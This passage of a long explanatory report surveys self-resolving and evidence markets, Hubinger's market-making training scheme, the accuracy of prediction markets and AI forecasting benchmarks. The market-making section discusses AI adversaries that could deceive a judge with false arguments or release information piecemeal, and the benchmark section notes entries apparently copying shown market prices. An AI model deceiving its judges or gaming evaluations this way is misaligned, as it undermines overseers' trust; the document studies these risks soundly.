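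An earlier trader might still mislead the last one, who reads the earlier forecasts and may believe them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this stops being profitable if enough traders with independent information come in between. Suppose each trader has one clue that points the right way 70% of the time. The paper's formula then requires 45 later traders to guarantee that a trader expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their own honest belief. It requires 11 if the clues are right 90% of the time. The formula errs on the safe side, so fewer might be enough. A clinic is unlikely to find 45 people who each know something different about its winter, and copies of one AI model wouldn't count toward that number.

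The proof also assumes that traders are rational, start from the same prior and each trade only once. *Carroll Mechanisms* questions the assumption that each trades only once and expects such a market to be hard to run when anyone may join, presumably because one person could pose as several traders. And honesty is a trader's best strategy only if the others are honest. The traders could instead all report "yes" when they mean "no", or all repeat the same forecast, which would earn them nothing from the scoring.

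Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to later work, but Lehmann reviews tests of related methods, which had mixed results. In a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people made forecasts on ten tasks. Some were paid for predicting what a group of proven forecasters would say. These participants were significantly more accurate than those without an accuracy incentive, and about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. However, the proven forecasters had been scored against real outcomes, so they were an unusually good reference.

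In a 2014 experiment, Gao and colleagues had people repeatedly report a simple signal and paid them by comparing their reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more truthful, though the experiment favored the flat fee because the game was easy to exploit and honesty took no effort. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in business or policy, partly because most are too complicated for participants to understand.

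### Letting the evidence decide

*Evidence Markets*, by Hossain and colleagues, describes markets that pay traders for evidence as well as forecasts, and that can use the evidence to settle the question. A market closes once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, each of which supports or refutes each possible answer.

The main example compares AI models. Suppose the clinic wants to know which of two models is better at summarizing patient histories, and traders submit 100 test cases. Model A gets 70 right and model B gets 50. The market then draws the winner at random, so A is more likely to win but not certain to. Each model's chance is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the share of cases it got right and τ is a setting called the temperature.

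The lottery limits what traders can gain by hiding evidence. Without it, someone who has bet on B might withhold every case that A gets right. The last column shows the limits that Hossain and colleagues' theorem implies for a trader who holds ten of the 100 cases.

| Temperature τ | Chance of a ruling for A | Most that withholding ten cases can change a trader's estimate of that chance |
|---|---|---|
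| 0.1 | 88% | 50 percentage points |
| 1 | 55% | 5 percentage points |

At the higher temperature, hiding evidence achieves little, but the ruling is close to random, so the contract on A would trade near 55 cents even if everyone knew A was clearly better. Hossain and colleagues respond that the market's sponsor can ignore the random ruling and look at the evidence. That seems right for comparing models, where the test cases are useful in themselves, but it means the price can no longer be used to settle the question.

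The method fits the dispute about the clinic's winter less well. Every piece of evidence that the market accepts counts equally toward the ruling, so 60 anecdotes about patients who ignored a text could outweigh 40 sets of attendance records. Fabricated evidence could also change the ruling directly. By the paper's own account, the whole market could fail if the language model that checks submissions errs.

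### Predicting a judge's final opinion

The assistant and the manager could instead bet on what a judge will think after hearing the arguments. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) turns this idea into a method for training AI systems to answer questions that people can't easily check. The method uses a human judge and two models, here called the predictor and the adversary.

1. The predictor forecasts the probability that the judge will give at the end.
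2. The adversary offers the argument that it expects to move this forecast the most, in either direction.
3. The predictor makes a new forecast in light of the argument.
4. The two repeat the last two steps until the forecast is stable, and the judge then reads all the arguments and gives a probability.

Training rewards the adversary for the size of each change and the predictor for forecasts close to the judge's final probability. Developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

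Suppose the question is whether text messages caused most of the clinic's rise in missed appointments, and the judge manages another clinic. An early run might go like this.

| Adversary's argument | Predictor's forecast | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | |
| The rise began in the week of the switch | 70% | 30 |
| Two nearby clinics that kept phone calls had the same rise | 35% | 35 |
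| Both of those clinics had also cut their evening hours | 60% | 25 |
| The flu outbreak was milder than last year's | 62% | 2 |

The run ends because the adversary has no arguments left that would matter much. If the judge reads the four arguments and answers 62%, the predictor's first forecast was off by 22 points and its third by 27. After training on many questions, the predictor should anticipate the arguments and forecast about 62% from the start, and no argument should then change its forecast much.

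The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. If a contract costs 50 cents and the trader can raise the chance of the event to 80%, buying "yes" returns $1.60 on average for each dollar. The profit grows with the gap between the price and the new probability. If the price stays the same despite such traders, it must already reflect anything they could do. Here the event is the judge's opinion, and the trader influences it by arguing.

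The adversary must optimize only for the effect of its next argument, because one that planned ahead would release information in small pieces to make the forecast swing as often as possible. In the example, its four arguments move the forecast by a total of 92 points, but presenting all four facts at once would have moved it by only 22. An earlier proposal by the researcher Katja Grace, which would pay a liar whenever their information changed one's mind, had the same flaw. Hubinger thinks it should be easier to check that a model doesn't plan beyond one step than that it doesn't plan beyond one conversation, but the post gives no tested way to check either.

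The arguments may also be false. The nearby clinics, for example, may never have cut their evening hours. Hubinger suggests letting the adversary question a saved copy of itself from the step when it made the claim, and inspect that copy's internal workings. The adversary would earn a reward for exposing the lie, because doing so would move the forecast again. This works only for lies that questioning can expose, and Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones.

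### Adding up a thousand numbers

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that debate can check longer chains of reasoning than the scheme can. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a human picks the winner.

Suppose the question is what 1,024 numbers add up to, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, one model states the total and the sums of the two halves. The judge checks that the halves add up to the total, and the opponent says which half's sum is wrong. They split that half in the same way, and after ten splits they reach a single number that the judge can look up. In market making, no opponent picks out the false step, so the judge has no reason to believe a claim about the sum of 512 numbers. A convincing argument therefore has to cover all 1,024.

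Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. For adding up a list, the judge would accept only two kinds of argument: that the sum of a single number is that number, and that the sum of a list equals the predictor's answers for its two halves added together. If the predictor predicts 30 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the adversary can point out that the predictor's answers for the two halves, 9 and 22, add up to 31. The predictor first has to learn the right answers for single numbers, because the adversary would profit from correcting any mistake. The same reasoning then applies to pairs, to fours and eventually to the whole list. A fully trained predictor would give the right total immediately.

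The commenter was not convinced, because this requires the judge to trust answers without being able to verify them. In arithmetic, each question breaks down into smaller ones, but in general an argument might be circular. For example, a predictor could wrongly use 2 + 5 = 8 to support 8 − 5 = 2, and then use 8 − 5 = 2 to support 2 + 5 = 8. In a debate, the opponent could point out the circle if it was short enough to fit in the transcript.

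The adversary might also distract the judge with a bad argument. If 100 numbers sum to about 1,000, it could pick two of the largest, 20 and 30, claim to have sampled them at random, and estimate the sum at 2,500. Hubinger answered that the adversary gains nothing in the long run from a misleading argument if a later one can undo it. The commenter doubted that a correction would always fit in the time available.

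Hubinger's reply seems sound for sums, but the question of whether text messages caused a bad winter doesn't divide into halves that the judge can check. A judge might break it into questions about flu, opening hours and the timing of the rise, and still misjudge how the answers fit together.

### A test with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, all well behind today's best. One copy of a model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy argued for whatever would move that probability most, and the first copy answered again. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first and last answers.

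The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on five sets of questions. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday moral dilemmas, and ETHICS tests moral judgment.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
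| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(The paper prints −1.0 for the GPT models on the justice questions, but its figures for the five models average −0.3.)

Individual results differed widely from the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, while the two open-weight GPT models became less accurate on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most, because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved it more.

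The experiment tested only part of Hubinger's proposal. It had no human judge and no training, so the first copy was revising its own opinion rather than predicting someone else's. The researchers measured the gain only against the model's first answer, so some of it may have come from thinking again. The stopping rule was loose enough to count probabilities of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.61 as stable, even though the answer had changed from "no" to "yes". The researchers also assumed that both copies were acting in good faith, so the experiment doesn't show what a deceptive adversary could do.

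### Paying for information that holds up

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends Hubinger's scheme from yes-or-no forecasts to other decisions. It starts from a problem with paying for information as soon as it seems useful. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the text-messaging system will fail. A seller reveals that it failed at another clinic, which raises the manager's estimate to 40%. The seller also knows that the other clinic had an outdated version, and learning this would lower the manager's estimate to 20%.

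If the manager pays according to the expected improvement in the log score, judged right after reading, the first fact alone is worth 0.31, but both facts together are worth only 0.04. The seller therefore does not mention the outdated version.

Their solution is to wait until nobody has anything to add and then judge each contribution using everything that has come out. Suppose one copy of a model reveals the failure and a second reveals the outdated version. Judged at the final 20%, moving the estimate from 10% to 40% was a mistake, and its value is

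0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.05.

Moving the probability from 40% to 20% is worth +0.09. The first copy would have done better by revealing both facts, which would have earned it 0.04. In equilibrium, no later copy can profit from adding to the first contribution, so the others stay silent.

The paper also describes a market in which a language model inspects information before deciding whether to buy it for a user. The market is recursive because the model can return to it for advice on whether the information is reliable, then for advice on that advice. The information from each step has to remain available for the final decision. Someone who hears only that raw legumes are toxic might choose rice. Learning that boiling removes the toxins would let them choose boiled legumes, which are healthier in this example. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for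 such a market but report no experiments on whether it improves decisions.

They also show that a correct claim can lose because defending it costs too much. Suppose the claim would improve a decision by 1 unit, but a cheap, misleading objection would defeat it unless someone spent 100 units on an answer. Nobody will pay for the answer, so nobody makes the claim. In the clinic's dispute, a vague remark about flu could defeat the assistant's explanation if refuting it required months of work on patient records.

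### When everyone settles on a wrong answer

A random check by a doctor compares at least some forecasts with the facts, while the other substitutes compare forecasts only with what traders, a judge or a language model ends up accepting. If every trader has read the same mistaken article about text messages, a self-resolving market will reward them for repeating the mistake. A trader who knows better can profit only by convincing later traders.

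Market making has the same weakness even if the training works perfectly. A stable forecast means that no argument the adversary can find would change the judge's mind. The answer may be right, or the judge may not understand the argument that would correct it. If the judge is the user who disagreed with the assistant, the predictor learns to predict what that user can be persuaded of, which is a poor training target for an assistant that already defers too much to its users.

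The clinic can estimate how serious the problem is by mixing in questions whose answers are known, but not to the judge, and checking the judge's calibration on those. A good result may still overstate the judge's calibration on the other questions, because questions with known answers are probably easier.

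## How accurate prediction markets are

A market on the clinic's missed appointments would give the manager a price months before the records settle the bet. How much the manager should trust that price depends partly on how accurate similar prices have been. Economists have studied the accuracy of market prices since the late 1980s, mostly in election markets, and by 2026 they had data on hundreds of millions of trades.

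### The older record

The University of Iowa has run small real-money markets on US elections since 1988. One type of contract pays in proportion to a party's share of the vote, so its price is a forecast of that share. In presidential elections through 2020, these forecasts missed by an average of 1.34 percentage points. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared them with polls and found that the market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. Its advantage was bigger further ahead of the election.

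The comparison is a little unfair to polls, because a poll in June measures opinion in June, and big leads tend to shrink before November. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) adjusted the polls for this tendency and found that the adjusted polls forecast better than the Iowa prices, even though the prices had beaten the unadjusted polls.

Dreber and colleagues (2015) had researchers trade on which psychology findings would hold up when others repeated the experiments. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29 of 41 findings, or 71%, compared with 58% for a survey of the participants before trading. However, 25 of the 41 replications failed, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right 61% of the time, more often than the survey but less often than the markets.

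### A million forecasts

The largest study so far appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts, covering ten years and 12 subjects, from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, which collects forecasts without any trading. Tabarrok (2026) quotes the main result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, which is that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time.

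There were exceptions in some of the subjects that matter most. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The researchers advise anyone who uses the forecasts for decisions to allow for these biases. An earlier version of the researchers' paper, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed." The published abstract claims only that the forecasts are informative in aggregate.

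The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, before much of the relevant news had arrived. They became more accurate as the event approached, but NEWSru.co.il reports that this was mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a poor standard for judging markets, because a market that gave both teams a 50% chance in every basketball game would be perfectly calibrated.

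The same is true of any market that always gives the base rate, which is how often an event happens in general. Suppose 1,000 clinics switch to text messages and 300 then have a missed-appointment rate above 12%. Three markets forecast the result for each clinic.

| Market | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all 1,000 clinics | 300 passed 12% | 0.210 |
| B | 10% for 500 clinics, 50% for the other 500 | 50 and 250 passed 12% | 0.170 |
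| C | 5% for 700 clinics, 80% for the other 300 | 15 and 285 passed 12% | 0.036 |

Market A is perfectly calibrated, but a manager who knew the base rate would learn nothing from it. Market B is also perfectly calibrated, and it separates low-risk clinics from high-risk ones. Market C is slightly miscalibrated, since 95% rather than 80% of the clinics in its high-risk group passed 12%, but it is by far the most useful.

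The Brier score captures this because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + base rate × (1 − base rate).

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often the event happened when the market made that forecast. Separation is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate. The last part depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Market A scores 0 − 0 + 0.21, and Market C scores 0.007 − 0.181 + 0.21.

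Judging how informative a market's prices are requires comparing them with another forecast of the same events. Decker made such comparisons and found that the markets consistently beat every alternative except sports betting odds, which also come from a market. On geopolitical questions, they beat Uppsala University's model of combat deaths. Decker cautions that people without a prediction market might not have relied on those alternatives, so the results don't measure exactly how much information the markets added.

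### The 2024 election

Just before the 2024 presidential election, forecasters who weren't betting real money, such as Metaculus and the statistician Nate Silver, gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance of winning. His odds were about 60% on Polymarket and other real-money exchanges.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared daily Brier scores and found that every market was more accurate than every poll-based model in the 2024 national presidential race, which Trump won. Kalshi also beat all of those models in the state and Senate races. But on control of the House of Representatives, a trader who bet a little on Kalshi each day, using forecasts from the polling site FiveThirtyEight, would have made 32 cents per dollar.

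It is tempting to conclude that the markets knew something the pollsters didn't. But a presidential election is only one event, even if researchers score it every day for months. *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, works out how much it should change anyone's mind. Its writer had been 90% sure that 50% was the right forecast and 60% the wrong one. After Trump's victory, Bayes' rule gives

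(0.9 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.88.

The writer should therefore still have been 88% sure. Results from individual states add less evidence than they seem to, because Trump won all seven swing states, and whatever helped him in one probably helped in the others. Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* found that the prediction markets were too volatile and overestimated Trump's chances, and that options on the S&P 500 stock index forecast the election better, but this finding also rests on one election.

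Markets did less well across a wider range of contracts on the same campaign. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political contracts on four exchanges in the last five weeks before the election and counted how often the market had leaned toward the right outcome. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) gives the figures as 93% for PredictIt, 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. Kalshi and Polymarket differed because they listed different contracts. Polymarket in particular had many on things like a candidate's exact margin of victory or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech, and these were the least accurate.

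DL News quotes a critic who thinks the researchers should have measured calibration. The objection has some merit, because a low share of correct predictions doesn't mean the prices were wrong. If every contract on an exchange traded at 67 cents and the prices were perfectly calibrated, the favored outcome would happen 67% of the time.

The objection doesn't apply to Clinton and Huang's other finding, that prices were inconsistent. Contracts on a Harris win and a Trump win should together cost $1, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't. Ignoring fees, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit, as with a Dutch book. The gaps became more common near the election, when the most people were trading. Prices for the same event also differed between exchanges and often moved on different days. At least some prices must have been wrong by a few cents. An error that small doesn't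 matter to someone who wants to know whether a race is close, but it does matter if a decision depends on whether the price is above or below 50 cents.

### When 70 cents means 83%

How wrong a price is likely to be depends on the subject and on the time left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and period, Le estimated a number b that converts prices into the frequencies that followed. Leaving aside a small correction for bias toward "yes" or "no", the conversion is

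actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^b.

Prices are right when b is 1 and too close to 50% when b is above 1. For example, a political contract at 70 cents implies odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. For politics on Kalshi, b was 1.83 between two days and a week before a contract ended. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives odds of 4.7, or a probability of about 83%. The table applies Le's estimates to a 70-cent price at other times and for other subjects.

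| Time left | Politics | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 76% | 72% | 64% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 78% | 71% | 68% |
| Two days to a week | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| Over a month | 81% | 81% | 76% |

Sports prices were close to right in the last week before a game but too close to 50% before that. Weather prices in the last day were too far from 50%. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every stage, including on Polymarket. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise, so the result for any one subject and time period is less reliable than the general pattern.

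The interest traders lose on money tied up in a contract may partly explain why prices are too close to 50% when the contract has months to run, but it doesn't explain why favorites in political markets were still underpriced the day before the result.

Prices that are too close to 50% make favorites too cheap and unlikely events too expensive, a pattern gamblers have known for decades as the favorite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts. They calculated what each purchased contract would have earned if held to the end. Contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, and those that cost 90 cents or more earned 0.8 cents per dollar. At those rates, a contract priced at 5 cents pays off about 4% of the time, and one priced at 95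 cents about 96% of the time.

The result depends on how one takes the average. Longshots lost 6% when every contract had equal weight, but gained 4% when every event did. An event can have many contracts, such as an election with one for each candidate. Suppose longshots lose 5% in an event with ten contracts and gain 10% in an event with only one. The average over the 11 contracts is a loss of 3.6%, but the average over the two events is a gain of 2.5%. On Polymarket, longshots did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money. Even the 19% loss is uncertain, because the range of plausible values includes zero.

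The bias was consistent in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports, where bets on longshots made money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could not identify a cause. Inexperience and fees don't fully explain the bias, because experienced accounts also lost money on longshots, as did buyers in markets with no reported fees.

An error of one percentage point is trivial for many purposes, but it can matter to a manager who worries about a rare disaster, such as a failure that wipes out the appointment records. If the price were 5 cents and the true chance 4%, a manager who relied on the price would overestimate the danger by a quarter.

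### Against experts and simple formulas

Economic statistics are a good test of prediction markets because professionals forecast the same numbers. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's forecasts of interest rates, inflation and unemployment with professional surveys and futures prices. Kalshi's forecasts were generally about as accurate, and on some measures more accurate.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with excellent records in forecasting contests, has published a comparison less favorable to Polymarket. In *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, the company's forecasters were more accurate than Polymarket on central-bank decisions, with an average Brier score of 0.102 compared with 0.126. The company chose the test and had an obvious interest in the result, but both sides answered the same questions.

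Markets have done much worse on disease, the subject closest to the clinic's. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) examined 16 Polymarket contracts on weekly flu hospitalizations in the United States between January and May 2026. Traders bet on which range the season's total rate would fall into. The paper compared the markets with FluSight, a project in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combines forecasts from research teams.

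Polymarket ranked near the 17th percentile of the individual teams and was less accurate than the combined forecast on every measure. (The paper's text and its figure give slightly different rankings.) A weak forecast can still be valuable if it contains information the others lack, so Dudley and Magdaleno also looked for the best mixture of the market and the combined forecast. By Brier score, the best mixture gave the market no weight.

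No comparable project exists for measles, so the researchers used a standard statistical formula that extrapolates from past case counts. The formula beat Polymarket in every month they tested, with a log score about 34% better. Traders could have looked up the same counts, run the same formula and added anything they knew from the news. The test also favored the market, because it included prices from the whole time a contract was traded, including days when traders had newer figures than the formula used.

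Some of the mistakes were elementary. A season's total can't go down, yet in the first flu market traders put almost 8% of the probability on totals below the one already reported. That share fell to about 1% within a few weeks but never reached zero. Anyone could have made a safe profit by betting against those outcomes, but only $15,000 to $25,000 changed hands in an average week, so the profit was probably too small for anyone to bother.

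Kalshi had similar trouble during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its weekly contracts on case numbers averaged about $8,000 in trading, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk (2026). One was on whether Germany would exceed 35,000 cases in the last week of December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, but Germany did exceed that number. Events with a 3% chance should sometimes happen, so this miss alone proves little, but the article mentions several.

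Dudley and Magdaleno studied only one exchange, two diseases and one season. Still, the measles result is hard to excuse, because the formula takes minutes to set up.

### Whether more money helps

Researchers have found it hard to show that adding money to a market makes it more accurate, though it should if small markets do badly because they have too little money. Clinton and Huang found that election markets with more trading were no more accurate than those with less, after adjusting for the type of contract. In Asterisk's analysis of about 5,700 finished contracts on subjects that might inform someone's decisions, more trading went with better accuracy in contracts that lasted 90 days or more, but there was no clear relationship in shorter ones.

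Comparisons like these can mislead because traders choose where to bet. If the most popular questions are also the hardest, large markets will look inaccurate even if money improves their accuracy. In an October 2026 analysis, Decker avoids this problem by looking for money that entered markets by chance.

Decker checked whether prediction markets become more accurate when traders put winnings from other bets into them. Suppose two Polymarket traders take opposite sides of a presidential election at 50 cents. One also bets on New York's weather and the other on the Cleveland Cavaliers. Whoever wins the election bet tends to put some of the winnings into the markets they already know, so the election result sends extra money to either weather or basketball for reasons unrelated to how hard each is to predict. Decker traced these windfalls through linked accounts. To avoid confusing luck with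 the habits of active traders, Decker also simulated how much money each market would have received on average across the possible outcomes of the bets, and subtracted it.

The extra money didn't affect accuracy in the short run, because it didn't change prices. Decker takes this as a sign that the markets were already efficient. A lucky trader has more to spend but no new information, and if they pushed the price away from a sensible level, others could profit by pushing it back.

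The analysis doesn't show what happens over a longer period. Decker thinks traders who expect a large market are likely to spend months building a better model, but studying sudden windfalls can't reveal this effect. The analysis also provides little evidence about markets that start with almost no traders, since a windfall reaches a market only if someone with an account was already interested in it.

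In the clinic's market, giving the existing traders larger budgets would probably not make the price more accurate, but the owner could still pay someone to look for new information by announcing a subsidy beforehand.

### From elections to one clinic

Most of the evidence comes from a few popular subjects. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency account for about 90% of the money in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data. Sports alone make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, according to an article in Asterisk. The typical contract that the article's writer considered useful still attracted around $42,000 in trading in early 2026, which is probably more than a question about a clinic's reminder system would attract.

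Averages over large datasets can hide what happens in the smallest markets. Le left out markets with fewer than ten trades and counted trades rather than markets, so busier markets had more influence on the results. A clinic's contract might never reach ten trades. Even in the 2024 election, Kalshi was less accurate in its markets on individual House districts, which were open for only six days. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* attributes the lower accuracy to low volume.

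A small market can still be accurate. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders produce Polymarket's accuracy, while the rest mainly supply the money that those traders win. If so, the clinic needs only a few well-informed traders and a subsidy to replace the money that losing traders would have supplied. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) likewise found that small groups of proven forecasters did well, whether they traded in a market or stated probabilities. It also found that a market with an automated market maker using Hanson's logarithmic rule was more accurate than one where traders had to find one another, especially on questions with little activity.

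Companies have had some success with internal prediction markets. Chen and Plott (2002) set up markets among small groups of Hewlett-Packard employees to forecast printer sales. In six of the eight cases with an official forecast, the market came closer to actual sales. When 22 economists called for looser rules on prediction markets in 2008, they cited forecasts of these printer sales as one example, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026).

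Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third company they didn't name. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, and some employees had reasons to want a particular result. The markets' forecasts were still more accurate than those of the companies' experts, with squared error as much as 25% lower. Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, but this bias shrank as they gained experience.

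This is the most encouraging evidence for the clinic, since a receptionist knows about missed appointments much as an employee knows about sales or deadlines. But Google and Ford could draw on thousands of employees and run markets long enough for people to learn from their mistakes. Enthusiasm for one's own projects is also likely to be a problem at a clinic, where the staff may have chosen the messaging system themselves.

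The clinic could use points instead of money without losing much accuracy. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which a real-money exchange and a play-money exchange were about equally accurate on 208 American football games. Servan-Schreiber has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, so the argument serves a business interest. Football fans also study the teams whether or not anyone pays them, but nobody studies a clinic's attendance records for fun. Points might therefore work for collecting what the staff already know but not for getting them to investigate.

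The measles result suggests an easy check. Before opening a market, the manager can write down a simple forecast that takes no special knowledge, such as the clinic's rate over the previous 90 days or the share of similar clinics that passed 12% after switching. If 12 of 40 such clinics did, the simple forecast is 30%. When the market price is far from that figure, the manager should ask the traders why. They may know something about this clinic, such as how many of its patients have changed their phone numbers. If nobody can give a reason, the simple forecast is probably the better guide. The clinic should keep scoring both forecasts on later questions, because a market that is no more accurate than the simple forecast isn't worth subsidizing.

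## How AI forecasts compare with crowds and markets

Suppose the clinic opens its market and the contract trades at 40 cents, while the assistant still estimates 80%. Whether the manager should believe the assistant depends partly on how well AI systems forecast in general. Two public tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare them with skilled people on questions about future events. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on both. It is much less clear that they can beat a market price, and most assistants are not among the best systems.

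### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have learned them in training. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that expert forecasters were more accurate than the best model of the time.

Each round has 500 questions. Half come from templates filled in with public data, such as stock prices and interest rates. The other half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On these "market questions", forecasters also see the site's own price or forecast from ten days before their answers are due.

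ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, after adjusting for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the typical score of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, as 68.9. Someone would get that score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. The best specialized AI systems scored 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61.

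The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* first drew wide attention to the comparison with superforecasters in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, makes several forecasts with different models and has another model combine them. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between them 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

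Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because many involve unusual events, while looking up numbers and base rates, which language models do well, helps on the data questions.

### Old forecasts, many entries and copied prices

The comparison relies on forecasts that 39 superforecasters made more than two years ago, in July 2024, on one set of questions. The AI systems have been answering different questions since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, although teams usually beat individuals, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment again has a commercial stake in the argument, but the institute also says its comparison grows less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts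 in fall 2026.

The index can also mislead. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they hadn't made any new forecasts. The questions in the pool had become harder for markets, which changed the scale for everyone. Comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore have given a false result.

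Another objection is that with so many entries, a few will rank high by luck. Companies can enter several versions of a system, and by August ForecastBench had 527 entries with enough results on market questions to analyze.

The most serious objection is that a model can do well on market questions by copying the price it sees. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its instructions. Dominus found that one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. These matches don't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right."

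### Testing 527 forecasters against the price

Dominus compared each of the 527 entries with the market, using their Brier scores on the same questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were better.

The correction matters because some entries can appear to beat the market by luck. About 90 entries had scores so close to the market's that the true difference could be zero. An ordinary significance test would wrongly show 2.5% of these, or about two, beating the market. Two entries did beat it on that test, one of Cassi's and the 2024 superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate look because other people had singled them out before the recount. That argument is only partly convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for already being at the top of the leaderboard.

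ForecastBench scores entries against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price the entries were shown. So the 442 entries that Dominus describes as losing to the price they were shown lost to the newer one. Dominus estimates that copying the older price would score 70.9 on the index, and 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did better than that. Some of those 69 probably added information to the older price, though luck could also explain their scores.

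Weaker models forecast better when shown the market price, but they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged. The institute runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without it. They typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it.

### FutureEval

Metaculus avoids the copying problem in its own test, FutureEval, by hiding the human forecasts from the AI systems, which it calls bots. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots during the same season, so the human forecasts are always current. In spring 2026, the Pros and bots had 99 questions in common, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to go public.

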